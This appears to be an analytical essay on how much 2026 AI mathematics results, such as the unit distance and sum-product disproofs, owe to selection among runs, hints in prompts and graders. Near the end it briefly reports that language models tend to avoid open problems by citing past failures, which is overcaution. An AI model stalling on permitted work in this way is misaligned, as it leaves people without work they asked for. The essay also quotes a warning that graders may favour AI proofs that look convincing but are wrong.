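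Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Other mathematicians had been closing in on their own solution. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated before the announcement and that OpenAI denied all allegations. Lean can't settle such a dispute, because a formal proof doesn't record how anyone found it.

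### A test with a declared number of attempts

AI companies chose when to announce all these results, and outsiders rarely learned what else the companies had tried. As Tao said in his lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) accepts that the successes "function as an existence proof" but says they leave several questions open. Its main example is OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem.

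Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, therefore built a test with Bloom. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his list of open problems. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a human's solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

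The test rules out memorised solutions about as well as any test on open problems can. No solution to any of the 68 was known in August, and the latest training cut-off among the tested models was in June. The models had no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A forgotten paper could still contain a solution, but this is less likely for Problem 126, which asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. In repeated attempts, Astra found three proofs that appear to be distinct, and one overlooked paper is unlikely to explain all three. Their lower bounds grow like n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), while the earlier bound grew like log n.

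The formal statements are less certain to be correct. Google DeepMind's library already contained 50 of them, and an AI system wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI warned at the launch that its staff were not Lean experts and that there might be errors.

Epoch ran further attempts with the same version of Astra, some with larger budgets or a different setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once.

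| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Five is the right number for the existence claim, however many other attempts failed. The success rate should be taken from the result of two of 68, because Epoch fixed the conjectures, the budget and the number of attempts beforehand.

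The gap between two and five comes mainly from the budget. The ten solutions of Problems 74 and 126 each cost less than $300, and the four solutions of the other three problems each cost more. Astra disproved Problem 1 during the official run, but OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the run at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At the real prices, the disproof had cost $405, so Epoch didn't count it.

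The extra solutions were expensive. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved.

Repeated attempts also give some evidence of Astra's success rate on individual problems. If one ignores the differences in setup, six successes in six attempts put its rate on Problem 74 above 61%, with 95% confidence. One success in three attempts puts its rate on Problem 548 only above 1.7%. A few failures are just as uninformative. Epoch made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the 63 unsolved conjectures, between two and five on each. Even so, Astra could fail three times on a problem that it solves in half of its attempts.

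A model may also fail because writing the proof in Lean takes too much work. OpenAI's written proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore think their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

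On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each containing a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. This time, the company said it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Employees then picked the results that seemed particularly important to them, according to CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026).

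Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't the model's success rate on such problems. The employees may have left out correct solutions that they found dull, and some published families may contain mistakes. The results also didn't all come from the same procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most followed a fixed one, with an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standard. The exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

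OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt, but it didn't publish the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose them. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. His doubt concerns how much help the model had, which doesn't affect whether a proof that passes a sound check is correct.

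Many of the manuscripts have not had such a check. Around 11 October, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the remaining results could contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group did not endorse the findings.

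On 7 October, within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a proof, leaving 719. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true share with faults is probably higher, because few people can have read much of it so soon. Choosing results for their importance doesn't remove such errors and may even favour them, since a wrong proof of a famous conjecture looks more important than a correct proof of a minor one.

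The results with Lean proofs are better supported. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures as solved, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. Those solutions are public, so when Epoch compares a new model with others, it plans to leave out any conjecture solved before that model's training cut-off.

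## The unit distance proof: one run kept by an automatic grader

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Specialists have checked the proof, and the later Lean version makes an error unlikely. It is less clear how the proof came about. An automatic grader had passed it before any person read it, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of runs, though people describe the proof as generated "in one shot".

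### How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n - 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n (OpenAI, 2026).

A grid does better if one counts a longer distance and then shrinks the whole grid. In a grid of 100 by 100 points, 19,800 pairs lie at distance 1, but 56,248 lie at distance 5. Distance 5 is so common because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², so up to 12 grid points lie at that distance from any given one. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns all these into pairs at distance 1. Erdős chose distances whose squares are sums of two squares in as many ways as possible, and got

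n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. As n grows, C/log log n tends to zero, so the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In 1984, Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered that exponent since. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians wrote many papers on the problem but made little progress until May 2026.

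OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, a set of n points can have at least n^(1+δ) pairs that are exactly one unit apart. The proof gave no value for δ, but Sawin (2026) showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that 0.014 works. In a set of 10^100 points, that would mean about 25 pairs per point.

### The idea of the construction

The grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of -1. These numbers, called the Gaussian integers, factorise into primes as whole numbers do, and 25 is a sum of two squares in several ways because 5 = (2 + i)(2 - i).

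The new proof replaces the Gaussian integers with numbers from larger algebraic number fields, which contain the roots of more complicated equations. Each number in these fields corresponds to a list of f complex numbers, so it is a point in a space with f complex coordinates instead of one. Some of the numbers have absolute value 1 in every coordinate, so adding such a number to a point moves it exactly one unit in each coordinate. The construction takes the points inside a bounded region of this space and keeps only one coordinate of each, which places them in an ordinary plane. Any two points that differed by one of the special numbers are then exactly one unit apart.

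The gain comes from letting f grow. Suppose the region contains about A^f points, each with about B^f partners at distance 1, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. With n = A^f, each point has B^f = n^δ partners, where δ = log B / log A. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, δ would be about 0.1. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give a shorter version of the proof and work out an example in which δ is about 6 × 10^-38. Even that is enough, because any positive constant δ refutes the conjecture.

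Suitable fields are hard to find for ever larger f, because enough numbers must have absolute value 1 in every coordinate and the points must not thin out too quickly. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* gets the fields from Golod–Shafarevich theory, which guarantees infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before. Number theorists knew such towers well and had already used them to build codes and sphere packings, but almost nobody expected them to matter for points in a plane.

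### What people and software could have added

Alon and colleagues explain in a footnote that an internal OpenAI model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the mathematician Brett Wick adds, based on OpenAI's account, that the model received an AI-written statement of the problem and that its output went through an "AI grading pipeline" before any person looked at it.

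OpenAI first had to choose the problem. It was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement doesn't give the number of problems. If there were 1,000 and solving any of them would have made news, picking the one the model solved could add 10 bits. But few would have made this much news. On 16 April, Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems. If only those ten would have impressed people as much, the choice adds about 3 bits.

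The AI-written statement could have contained a hint. A request to disprove the conjecture would have suggested that it was false, which most experts didn't believe. Wick's experiment with a public model and a different open problem shows how much wording can matter. When he used prompts modelled on OpenAI's published style, the model produced a summary of the literature and a reminder that the problem was unsolved. When he told it to stop doing that and look for lemmas and counterexamples, it began to propose strategies, though he doesn't know whether they were any good.

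The statement could also have been wrong, as the wording of Problem 124 was. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* begins with a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) for some fixed C. That version would have been easier to refute than the usual one, but the model's theorem refutes both.

The grading pipeline selected the proof. If the model did write it in one pass, the grader sent back no corrections and could only keep or discard it. An automatic grader makes a large number of attempts (N) practical, because nobody has to read the failures. It also favours proofs that look convincing. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. This proof also had to convince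 experts, and Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, wrote that he quickly saw that it was correct.

The work with Codex is harder to judge. A sentence that fills a gap in an argument is mathematics, even if the person who adds it considers it exposition. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI did not release the model's original output, so outsiders can't compare the two versions. Bloom wrote that the original AI proof was completely valid. But according to the footnote, "AI proof" means the file after people had refined it, so his verdict may not apply to the raw output.

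The nine mathematicians then changed the mathematics and described their changes. OpenAI's proof has to control how several primes factorise in the tower of fields, which requires delicate balancing. After reading it, Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough. The mathematicians also used a simpler kind of tower and cited related work that OpenAI's paper had left out. Someone who reads only their version will see a shorter and tidier argument than the model's.

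### How many runs did it take?

The reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent* calls the result a "one-shot disproof". Wick argues in his Washington University in St. Louis essay that "one shot" most plausibly describes only the run that was kept, though a reader could easily think the model tried once. He reasons that nobody builds a grader for a process that produces a single answer, and that OpenAI could only have measured a success rate by sampling many attempts. On his reading, the phrase means that nobody had to assemble the proof by hand, and the paper omits the failed runs.

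Wick may be right, but his argument doesn't prove it. A company that runs a model once on each of several hundred problems also needs a grader. And OpenAI measured the success rate only after it verified the first proof, so all the repeated runs may have come later. Either way, the grader was selecting among runs, whether on this problem or across different problems.

OpenAI published a plot of the success rate against test-time compute, the amount of computing a model uses while it works on an answer. *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (2026), a personal news digest, reports that the model reaches the proof in up to 48% of attempts when it has more compute. If this second-hand figure is right, at least one of two attempts at that setting would succeed 73% of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 96% of the time.

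A success rate near one half would show that the proof wasn't just luck for a model with that much compute. We still wouldn't know how many runs came before the first proof, which may have used less compute. If the success rate was 1% at the original compute setting, OpenAI would have needed 100 runs on average to get one proof. Comparing the later runs with the original one also assumes that they used the same prompt and that the grader accepted only sound proofs.

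In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) compared OpenAI's curve with what repeated sampling would achieve. Two independent runs are less than twice as likely to produce a success as one, and a model that only made more random guesses in a longer run would improve no faster. Rybin found that longer reasoning raised the success rate more than extra samples would have. If he read the plot correctly, the model was building on its earlier work during a run rather than just making more guesses.

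Rybin also estimated what the successful run cost. OpenAI's summary of the reasoning is about 120 pages long, and he assumed that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, which would be one to two million tokens. That would cost at most $100 at the highest price he knew of for running a model, and $540 at the public price of GPT-5.5 Pro.

The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate leaves out any discarded runs, but it still gives a rough idea of how large N could have been. A thousand runs at $100 each would cost $100,000, which OpenAI could easily afford, while a million would cost $100 million. Selection among runs therefore probably added between 0 and 20 bits, and nearer 10 than 20 if there were many runs.

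### Could the model have got lucky?

When Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, first heard the news from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, he mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved the conjecture.

Gowers explains in his contribution to Alon and colleagues that a proof seemed to need a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and eventually getting lucky, without deep insight. He adds that he is not saying this happened. He was describing what he could imagine before he knew anything about the solution, and he says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the solution in detail.

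The conjecture concerns growth as n increases without limit, so a single set of points can't refute it. The model had to find an infinite family of sets, prove that the necessary fields exist and count the pairs. This rules out the simplest kind of luck, in which the model happens to find one small object that a program could test.

But the model did search. The number theorist Arul Shankar, who studied its reasoning, reports that it went quickly through a vast array of ideas from different parts of mathematics. It spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, and once it reached the crucial idea, it worked towards the proof quite methodically. Luck may have helped it reach that idea. We can't tell from the abridged reasoning how many other ideas it tried, because whoever shortened it may have removed dead ends.

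### Measuring a proof by the hints an expert would need

Gowers runs a research group in Cambridge that has been trying to define the difficulty of a mathematical problem. One informal idea is "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gowers's version for a proof is the length of the shortest string of bits that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct it.

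An expert can always do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k strings of that length. Gowers therefore suggests measuring difficulty by something like

2^k + t,

where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hint. Suppose, for example, that an expert needs ten million hours without a hint, 5,000 hours with a 10-bit hint and 100 hours with a 20-bit hint. If trying one string counts as an hour, the three totals are about 10,000,000, 6,000 and 1,050,000. The short hint is best, because a longer one would take too long to guess.

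Gowers admits that this formula leaves out the time spent trying possible hints. If the expert needs t hours to reject each string, the search could take up to 2^k × t hours. In the example, searching for the 10-bit hint would then take about five million hours, half the time needed without it.

For the unit distance proof, Gowers proposes three hints:

- look for a counterexample;
- take the best known construction and generalise it;
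- try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded in size.

A hint to look for a counterexample is worth more bits the more surprising it is. It would be worth one bit if a proof and a counterexample seemed equally likely. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. If an expert gave the conjecture a 3% chance of being false (an invented figure), the hint would be worth about 5 bits.

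Gowers thinks the advice to generalise the best known construction would have a very short code in a book of common hints, because mathematicians do this so often. He expects the advice to lead quickly from the Gaussian integers to other number fields.

Sawin suggested the hint about number fields when Gowers asked him what would have helped. Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, whereas the new proof changes the number system while keeping the primes fixed. Sawin thought the hint would have brought substantial progress but probably would not have turned the rest of the proof into an exercise.

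Gowers guesses that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short, though he says he is "speculating wildly". He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related problem, on the number of different distances among n points, would have needed a much longer sequence. If so, AI may have an advantage on problems with short hint sequences, because it can draw on so much mathematics and spend time on unlikely ideas. Gowers doubts that AI will stay limited to such problems for long.

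### A stricter chance baseline

Gowers proposed his measure to compare proofs, but it also gives a baseline for how likely a proof is to arise by chance. Random typing would not work as that baseline, because it is just as unlikely to produce a given false proof as a correct one of the same length.

A better baseline is a process that has an expert's knowledge and skill but guesses the hints at random. If the hints contain k bits, each guess is right with probability 2^-k. Gowers gives no value for k, so suppose it is 20, with 5 bits for looking for a counterexample, 3 for generalising the known construction and 12 for the advice about number fields. Each guess then has about a one in a million chance of being right. If each run of the model tries 1,000 ideas, a thousand runs would make a million guesses, with a 61% chance that at least one is right.

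On these figures, luck and selection together could explain why the model looked in the right place, but not the rest of the proof. The baseline already assumes that the model can recognise the right idea among a thousand others and turn three hints into a complete argument in research-level number theory. A sceptic who uses this baseline to dismiss the proof as luck therefore concedes most of the ability people wanted to know about.

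The main difficulty is that nobody knows k. Somebody would have to write the book of hints before seeing the proof, because afterwards they could give a short code to whatever had worked. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to find a counterexample and failed. He lists choices that Gowers's three hints don't fully settle, such as how large to make the region and how completely the primes should factorise, and each choice adds bits. He also warns that people are tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

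Wood's view suggests a smaller k. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as much time on it as they did on the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble them, and Wood too made her judgment after seeing the answer.

A measured success rate avoids some of this guesswork. A process that made 1,000 random guesses at 20 bits in each run would succeed in about 0.1% of runs. If the model finds the proof in 48% of runs with enough compute, it succeeds about 500 times as often. Luck would then be a poor explanation even for the choice of direction, unless the hints contained far fewer than 20 bits or the prompt supplied some of them.

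### Why mathematicians had missed it

Bloom gives four conditions a person had to meet to find this counterexample. They help separate the model's contribution from those of OpenAI and the existing literature.

| What the solver had to do | Where it came from in the model's case |
|---|---|
| Spend a lot of time on the problem | OpenAI's decision to run the model on it |
| Seriously try to disprove the conjecture | The model, or the wording of the statement it received |
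| Expect that generalising the grid to other number fields could work, and spend time on it | The model's reasoning, unless the prompt suggested it |
| Know enough class field theory, the theory behind the towers, to see that existing results supply the fields | Training on mathematical literature |

Few people were likely to meet all four conditions. Erdős had repeatedly said that he believed the conjecture, so Bloom thinks most people who worked on it had tried to prove it. A mathematician who did try other number fields would have seen nothing to suggest that fields of higher degree would help because, as Sawin explains, any fixed field gives the same growth as Erdős's grid. The improvement appears only if the degree keeps increasing while the primes stay fixed. Tsimerman had thought of increasing the degree, but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions often fail after a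 great deal of work.

A model can easily follow many such paths. Bloom sees this as typical of AI successes, which often come from persisting with an approach that a person would have dismissed as a waste of time. This persistence is an advantage, but it isn't the same as the ability to predict which approach will work.

### A rediscovery after the answer was public

If a second model found the same proof, that would be good evidence that the first result was not a fluke. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *Stellar Colosseum*. Stellar Colosseum is a Google Research system that runs many copies of a language model, has some of them criticize the others' ideas, and combines the results. After the disproof became public, they ran the system on the unit distance problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced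 a 22-page draft that used towers of number fields. Lin and colleagues say it independently arrived at the central architecture of OpenAI's solution.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to have learned the solution in training. Rybin listed it among current models on 29 May, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so its training data probably ended before the announcement. Google could have updated the model later under the same name, but Lin and colleagues don't mention this.

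The people running the system did know that the conjecture was false and that AI could refute it, which made the problem worth 15 rounds of computing. Speaking about the later sum-product result, Bloom told New Scientist that people try a bit harder once they know something might be possible. If the prompt asked for a counterexample or mentioned a bound of the form n^(1+ε), it also gave the system the hint that had surprised Gowers.

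Knowledge of OpenAI's proof could also have entered through the system itself, which can give its candidates different "assumed lines of attack" to make them differ. If someone who knew the proof wrote these for the unit distance problem, they could have included algebraic number theory. A reader would need the full prompts to rule this out.

The system also selected among candidates. For open problems, some of its searches begin with slightly over 100 candidates in a round. At that size, 15 rounds would produce about 1,500, and choosing among them could add 10 or 11 bits. Unlike OpenAI's one-shot run, the system passes criticism and partial results from one round to the next, so even a sound draft would not show what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do in a single run.

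The draft may not be sound. Lin and colleagues describe it as "pursuing" a bound of the form n^(1+ε) and report no outside check. On their benchmark of 300 theorem-proving tasks, the same system with the same model produced a proof that an automatic grader accepted 54% of the time, compared with 30% for the model alone. The draft is therefore better evidence that a second model can reach the idea of using towers of number fields than that it can complete the proof.

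## The sum-product conjecture: a hint in the prompt

Nobody can say how much it helped Lin and colleagues to know already that the unit distance conjecture was false. The effect of such a hint is easier to estimate for the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's. Several AI systems disproved it in 2026 with different amounts of help, and one researcher published all his prompts and counted his failures.

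### Few sums or few products

The conjecture compares how many different sums and how many different products a set of numbers produces. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 42 different products but only 19 different sums, because adding two of them (or one to itself) always gives a whole number from 2 to 20. The ten powers of two from 1 to 512 have only 19 products but 55 sums, the most that ten numbers can have.

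Erdős conjectured in 1976 that no large set of numbers can have both few sums and few products. For a set A of n numbers, let A + A be the set of sums and AA the set of products. Neither can have more than n(n + 1)/2 members, which grows like n². The conjecture says that for every ε > 0, A + A or AA has at least n^(2-ε) members once n is large enough. According to Computational Complexity, mathematicians widely believed the conjecture.

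In late May 2026, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues proved in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* that for some fixed c > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n real numbers with at most n^(2-c) sums and at most n^(2-c) products. They sketch a calculation that gives c = 0.00000087. With c this small, n must have more than a million digits before n^(2-c) falls to a tenth of n². The conjecture is still open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

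Their construction uses number fields of growing degree, as the unit distance proof does. In the fields they chose, each number corresponds to a list of d real numbers, and adding or multiplying two numbers adds or multiplies their lists entry by entry. They take a box P of algebraic integers, the field's equivalent of whole numbers, and a set G of units, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. The set A consists of all products of a unit from G and a number from P.

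Multiplying two units from G gives another unit of limited size, so there are at most C^d × |G| such products, for some constant C. If each member of A comes from only one pair, then |A| = |G| × |P|, and

|AA| ≤ C^d × |G| × |P|² = |A|² × C^d / |G|.

With enough units in G, the right-hand side is smaller than |A|² by a factor of at least 2^d. The sums lie in a somewhat larger box of algebraic integers, so there are few of them too. The size of A grows like C^d for a fixed constant C, so 2^d is a fixed power of n, as the disproof requires.

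Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's unit distance result inspired them to revisit using such fields. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and took one short lemma from it, but they describe the proof and its main ideas as almost entirely human.

### Two published proofs and no count of attempts

Boris Alexeev, who had given Problem 124 to Aristotle, also obtained a disproof of the sum-product conjecture from GPT-5.5 Pro. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI published the transcript. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) points out that a key prompt contained the unit distance proof and an instruction to use the same approach. He therefore regards the transcript as a test of the model under human guidance.

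The prompt revealed that the conjecture was false and that the counterexample should come from number fields of growing degree. It also included an explanation of where to find suitable fields. Alon and colleagues explain that the unit distance proof needs fields whose root discriminant stays bounded, which keeps their algebraic integers from becoming too sparse as the degree grows. The sum-product disproof needs the same property.

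The model still had to bring in units and show that not too many pairs gave the same member of A. Huang found that it did this differently from Bloom and colleagues. The transcript is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 Pro could adapt a new proof to a related problem, which is also how the human disproof began. It is not evidence that the model would have thought of number fields by itself.

For a prompt like this, listing the ideas in the answer and crossing out those already in the prompt is more informative than counting bits. A proof of many pages contains tens of thousands of bits by Shannon's estimate, but most of them have nothing to do with sums and products.

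Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then announced that an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had proved the theorem autonomously. Its proof, *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over ℝ*, uses the same basic construction and gives c = 0.00001, but it uses a different method to ensure that no two pairs have the same product. Every number in its set P leaves remainder 1 when divided by a huge whole number m. If two pairs had the same product, the ratio of their units would also leave remainder 1, so the ratio minus 1 would be a multiple of m. But every entry in its list is smaller than m, and the only such multiple is zero, so the two units are equal and the pairs are the same.

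Readers can check this argument, but Huang notes that the exact model and the agent are not public, and that nobody has reported how often a run succeeds or what it costs. A single run of an agent may also contain many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes a system that Anthropic staff used on the unit distance problem. Isolated copies of the model work on the problem, then one copy summarises their ideas and passes them to others. If Alpöge's agent worked similarly, readers who knew the number of runs would still know little about the number of attempts.

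### Eight runs with the same prompts

Huang published his own experiment on 24 July 2026. He used a version of GPT-5.5 Pro dated 23 April, before either conjecture was disproved, and switched off web search and all other tools. The model therefore could not have read the human disproof or the unit distance proof.

Each trial was a three-round conversation. An opening message told the model that mathematicians had recently proved and accepted the theorem, and that its task was to construct a proof independently. The first prompt stated the theorem, added that it disproves the conjecture over the real numbers, and asked for the most promising approach, with a plan and a list of gaps. The second asked for a complete proof. The third asked the model to look for errors in its proof and write it out again.

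The model produced a correct proof in seven of the eight trials, using an average of 132,400 reasoning tokens per trial. In trial 2, its first plan went in the wrong direction and it didn't find a way to correct it, but it identified the gap in its argument and didn't present the proof as finished. Trial 1 also began badly, and the model didn't find an approach that worked until the second round.

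The prompts don't mention number fields or units, so they gave away far less than Alexeev's. They did reveal that the conjecture was false, a hint worth at least one bit on Gowers's measure. Erdős had asked the question for the whole numbers, the real numbers and the complex numbers, and the prompts also revealed where it was false. Choosing one of three cases is worth at most 1.6 bits. The whole-number case is still open, and without this second hint a model might have spent its effort there.

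### What seven successes in eight trials establish

Because Huang reported his failure as well as his successes, one can estimate the model's success rate from both sides. The usual 95% interval runs from the rate at which seven or more successes would have a probability of 2.5% to the rate at which seven or fewer would have that probability. For a success rate r, these conditions are

8r^7(1 - r) + r^8 = 0.025 and 1 - r^8 = 0.025,

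which give 47% and 99.7%.

| AI result | Help the model received | What was published | What follows for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, prompted by Alexeev | The unit distance proof and an instruction to use its approach | One transcript | Above zero |
| Claude Mythos agent, announced by Alpöge | Described as autonomous | One proof | Above zero |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, tested by Huang | The statement that the theorem is true | Eight trials, seven correct | 47% to 99.7% |

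Even if Alexeev and Alpöge had each made one attempt and succeeded, the one-sided lower bound on each success rate would be 5%. The same calculation for Huang's trials gives 53%.

The interval applies only to this theorem, this model and these prompts. It also depends on Huang's marking, since he checked all the proofs himself after GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro helped him understand them. A reader who knows a theorem is true may overlook a gap in its proof. But if Huang had wrongly accepted three of the seven, the interval would still be 16% to 84%. He published the proofs and intermediate outputs, so other mathematicians can check his verdicts.

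Luck is a poor explanation for such a rate. Suppose the model could find the idea of using high-degree number fields only by guessing, with a one in 1,000 chance per guess and 100 guesses per trial. It would then find the idea in about 10% of trials, and the chance of finding it in at least seven of eight would be about one in two million. Even if Huang had tried 1,000 versions of his prompts and reported only the best one, the chance of such a result would be no more than about one in 2,000.

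### Seven proofs that differ

A high success rate doesn't rule out memory. The main evidence against memory here is the date of the model version, and the differences between the proofs add to it.

Five of the seven proofs multiply units by algebraic integers, as the human proof does, but they differ in how they handle pairs with the same product. One uses essentially the method of Bloom and colleagues. Another shifts every number in P by the same whole number q and shows that, for all but finitely many q, no two pairs have the same product. A third avoids the problem because it needs only that A is at least as large as P.

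The remaining two proofs don't use units at all. They take every algebraic integer whose list of real numbers y satisfies

|y_1|^p + ... + |y_d|^p ≤ T^p × d

for a small positive p and some number T. Adding or multiplying two such lists gives a list that satisfies a similar condition with different constants, and this limits the number of sums and products. Huang says that these two proofs differ substantially from all the public ones. A model reciting one memorised proof would not have produced them alongside the other five.

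The diversity also makes the theorem look easier, because a solver has more chances to find a proof when many different ones exist. All seven proofs, like the three public ones, start from an infinite sequence of fields with growing degree and bounded root discriminant, and they differ only after that step.

The model's training data could have included material about such fields. It might also have included a suggestion to try them on sums and products, because Bloom and colleagues say they "revisited" that possibility. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 Pro could build a proof from this starting point than that it was the first source of the idea.

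### Does a one-bit hint only double the cost?

Huang acknowledges that his prompt revealed the conjecture was false. He replies that someone who didn't know this could have the agent attempt a proof and a disproof in separate runs, which would roughly double the compute. Counting the failed trial, the agent used 151,300 reasoning tokens per correct proof, so it would need about 303,000 without the hint.

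This assumes that a model works just as well without being told that a proof exists. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that, in many mathematicians' experience, language models try to avoid open problems by pointing to people's failed attempts. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar reluctance. A research version of Claude tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and none worked. An employee told it to try again and sent little more than messages such as "keep going". Claude then worked for a day and a half. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a known result on a related question. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped, but it reports no comparison run without encouragement, and the second attempt also went much deeper.

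The sum-product conjecture provides a more direct test. *An unconditional chain, not asserted*, a document that Anthropic hosts, describes an AI solver that had no hints and no access to earlier work on the problem. It was told to resolve the conjecture, but not whether to prove or disprove it. The solver built a set from units and algebraic integers, and a separate pass then looked for faults in the argument. It found two that were easy to repair: a constant that was too small and a missing condition on the fields.

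The solver first presented its result as conditional on an unproved assumption about the number of units. The checking pass concluded that the assumption followed from published theorems, so the argument would disprove the conjecture outright. The solver then declined to claim a disproof, writing that, given the experts' consensus, the conclusion was "far more likely to indicate an undetected error than to be true".

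The solver's approach was almost certainly sound, because the Claude Mythos proof uses the same published bound to settle the same question about units. More persistence would have helped little, because the solver had already done nearly all the work. It needed a reason to trust the result, and the opening message in Huang's trials gave it one.

The model's caution was reasonable, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that if the conjecture is false, a run finds a sound disproof half the time. Suppose also that 5% of runs produce a flawed disproof that passes checking, whether or not the conjecture is false. A solver that gives the conjecture a 3% chance of being false should then give an apparently sound disproof only about a 23% chance of being correct. If the solver knows that the conjecture is false, that figure rises to 91%. The hint therefore affects what the model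 does with a finished argument as well as where it looks for one.

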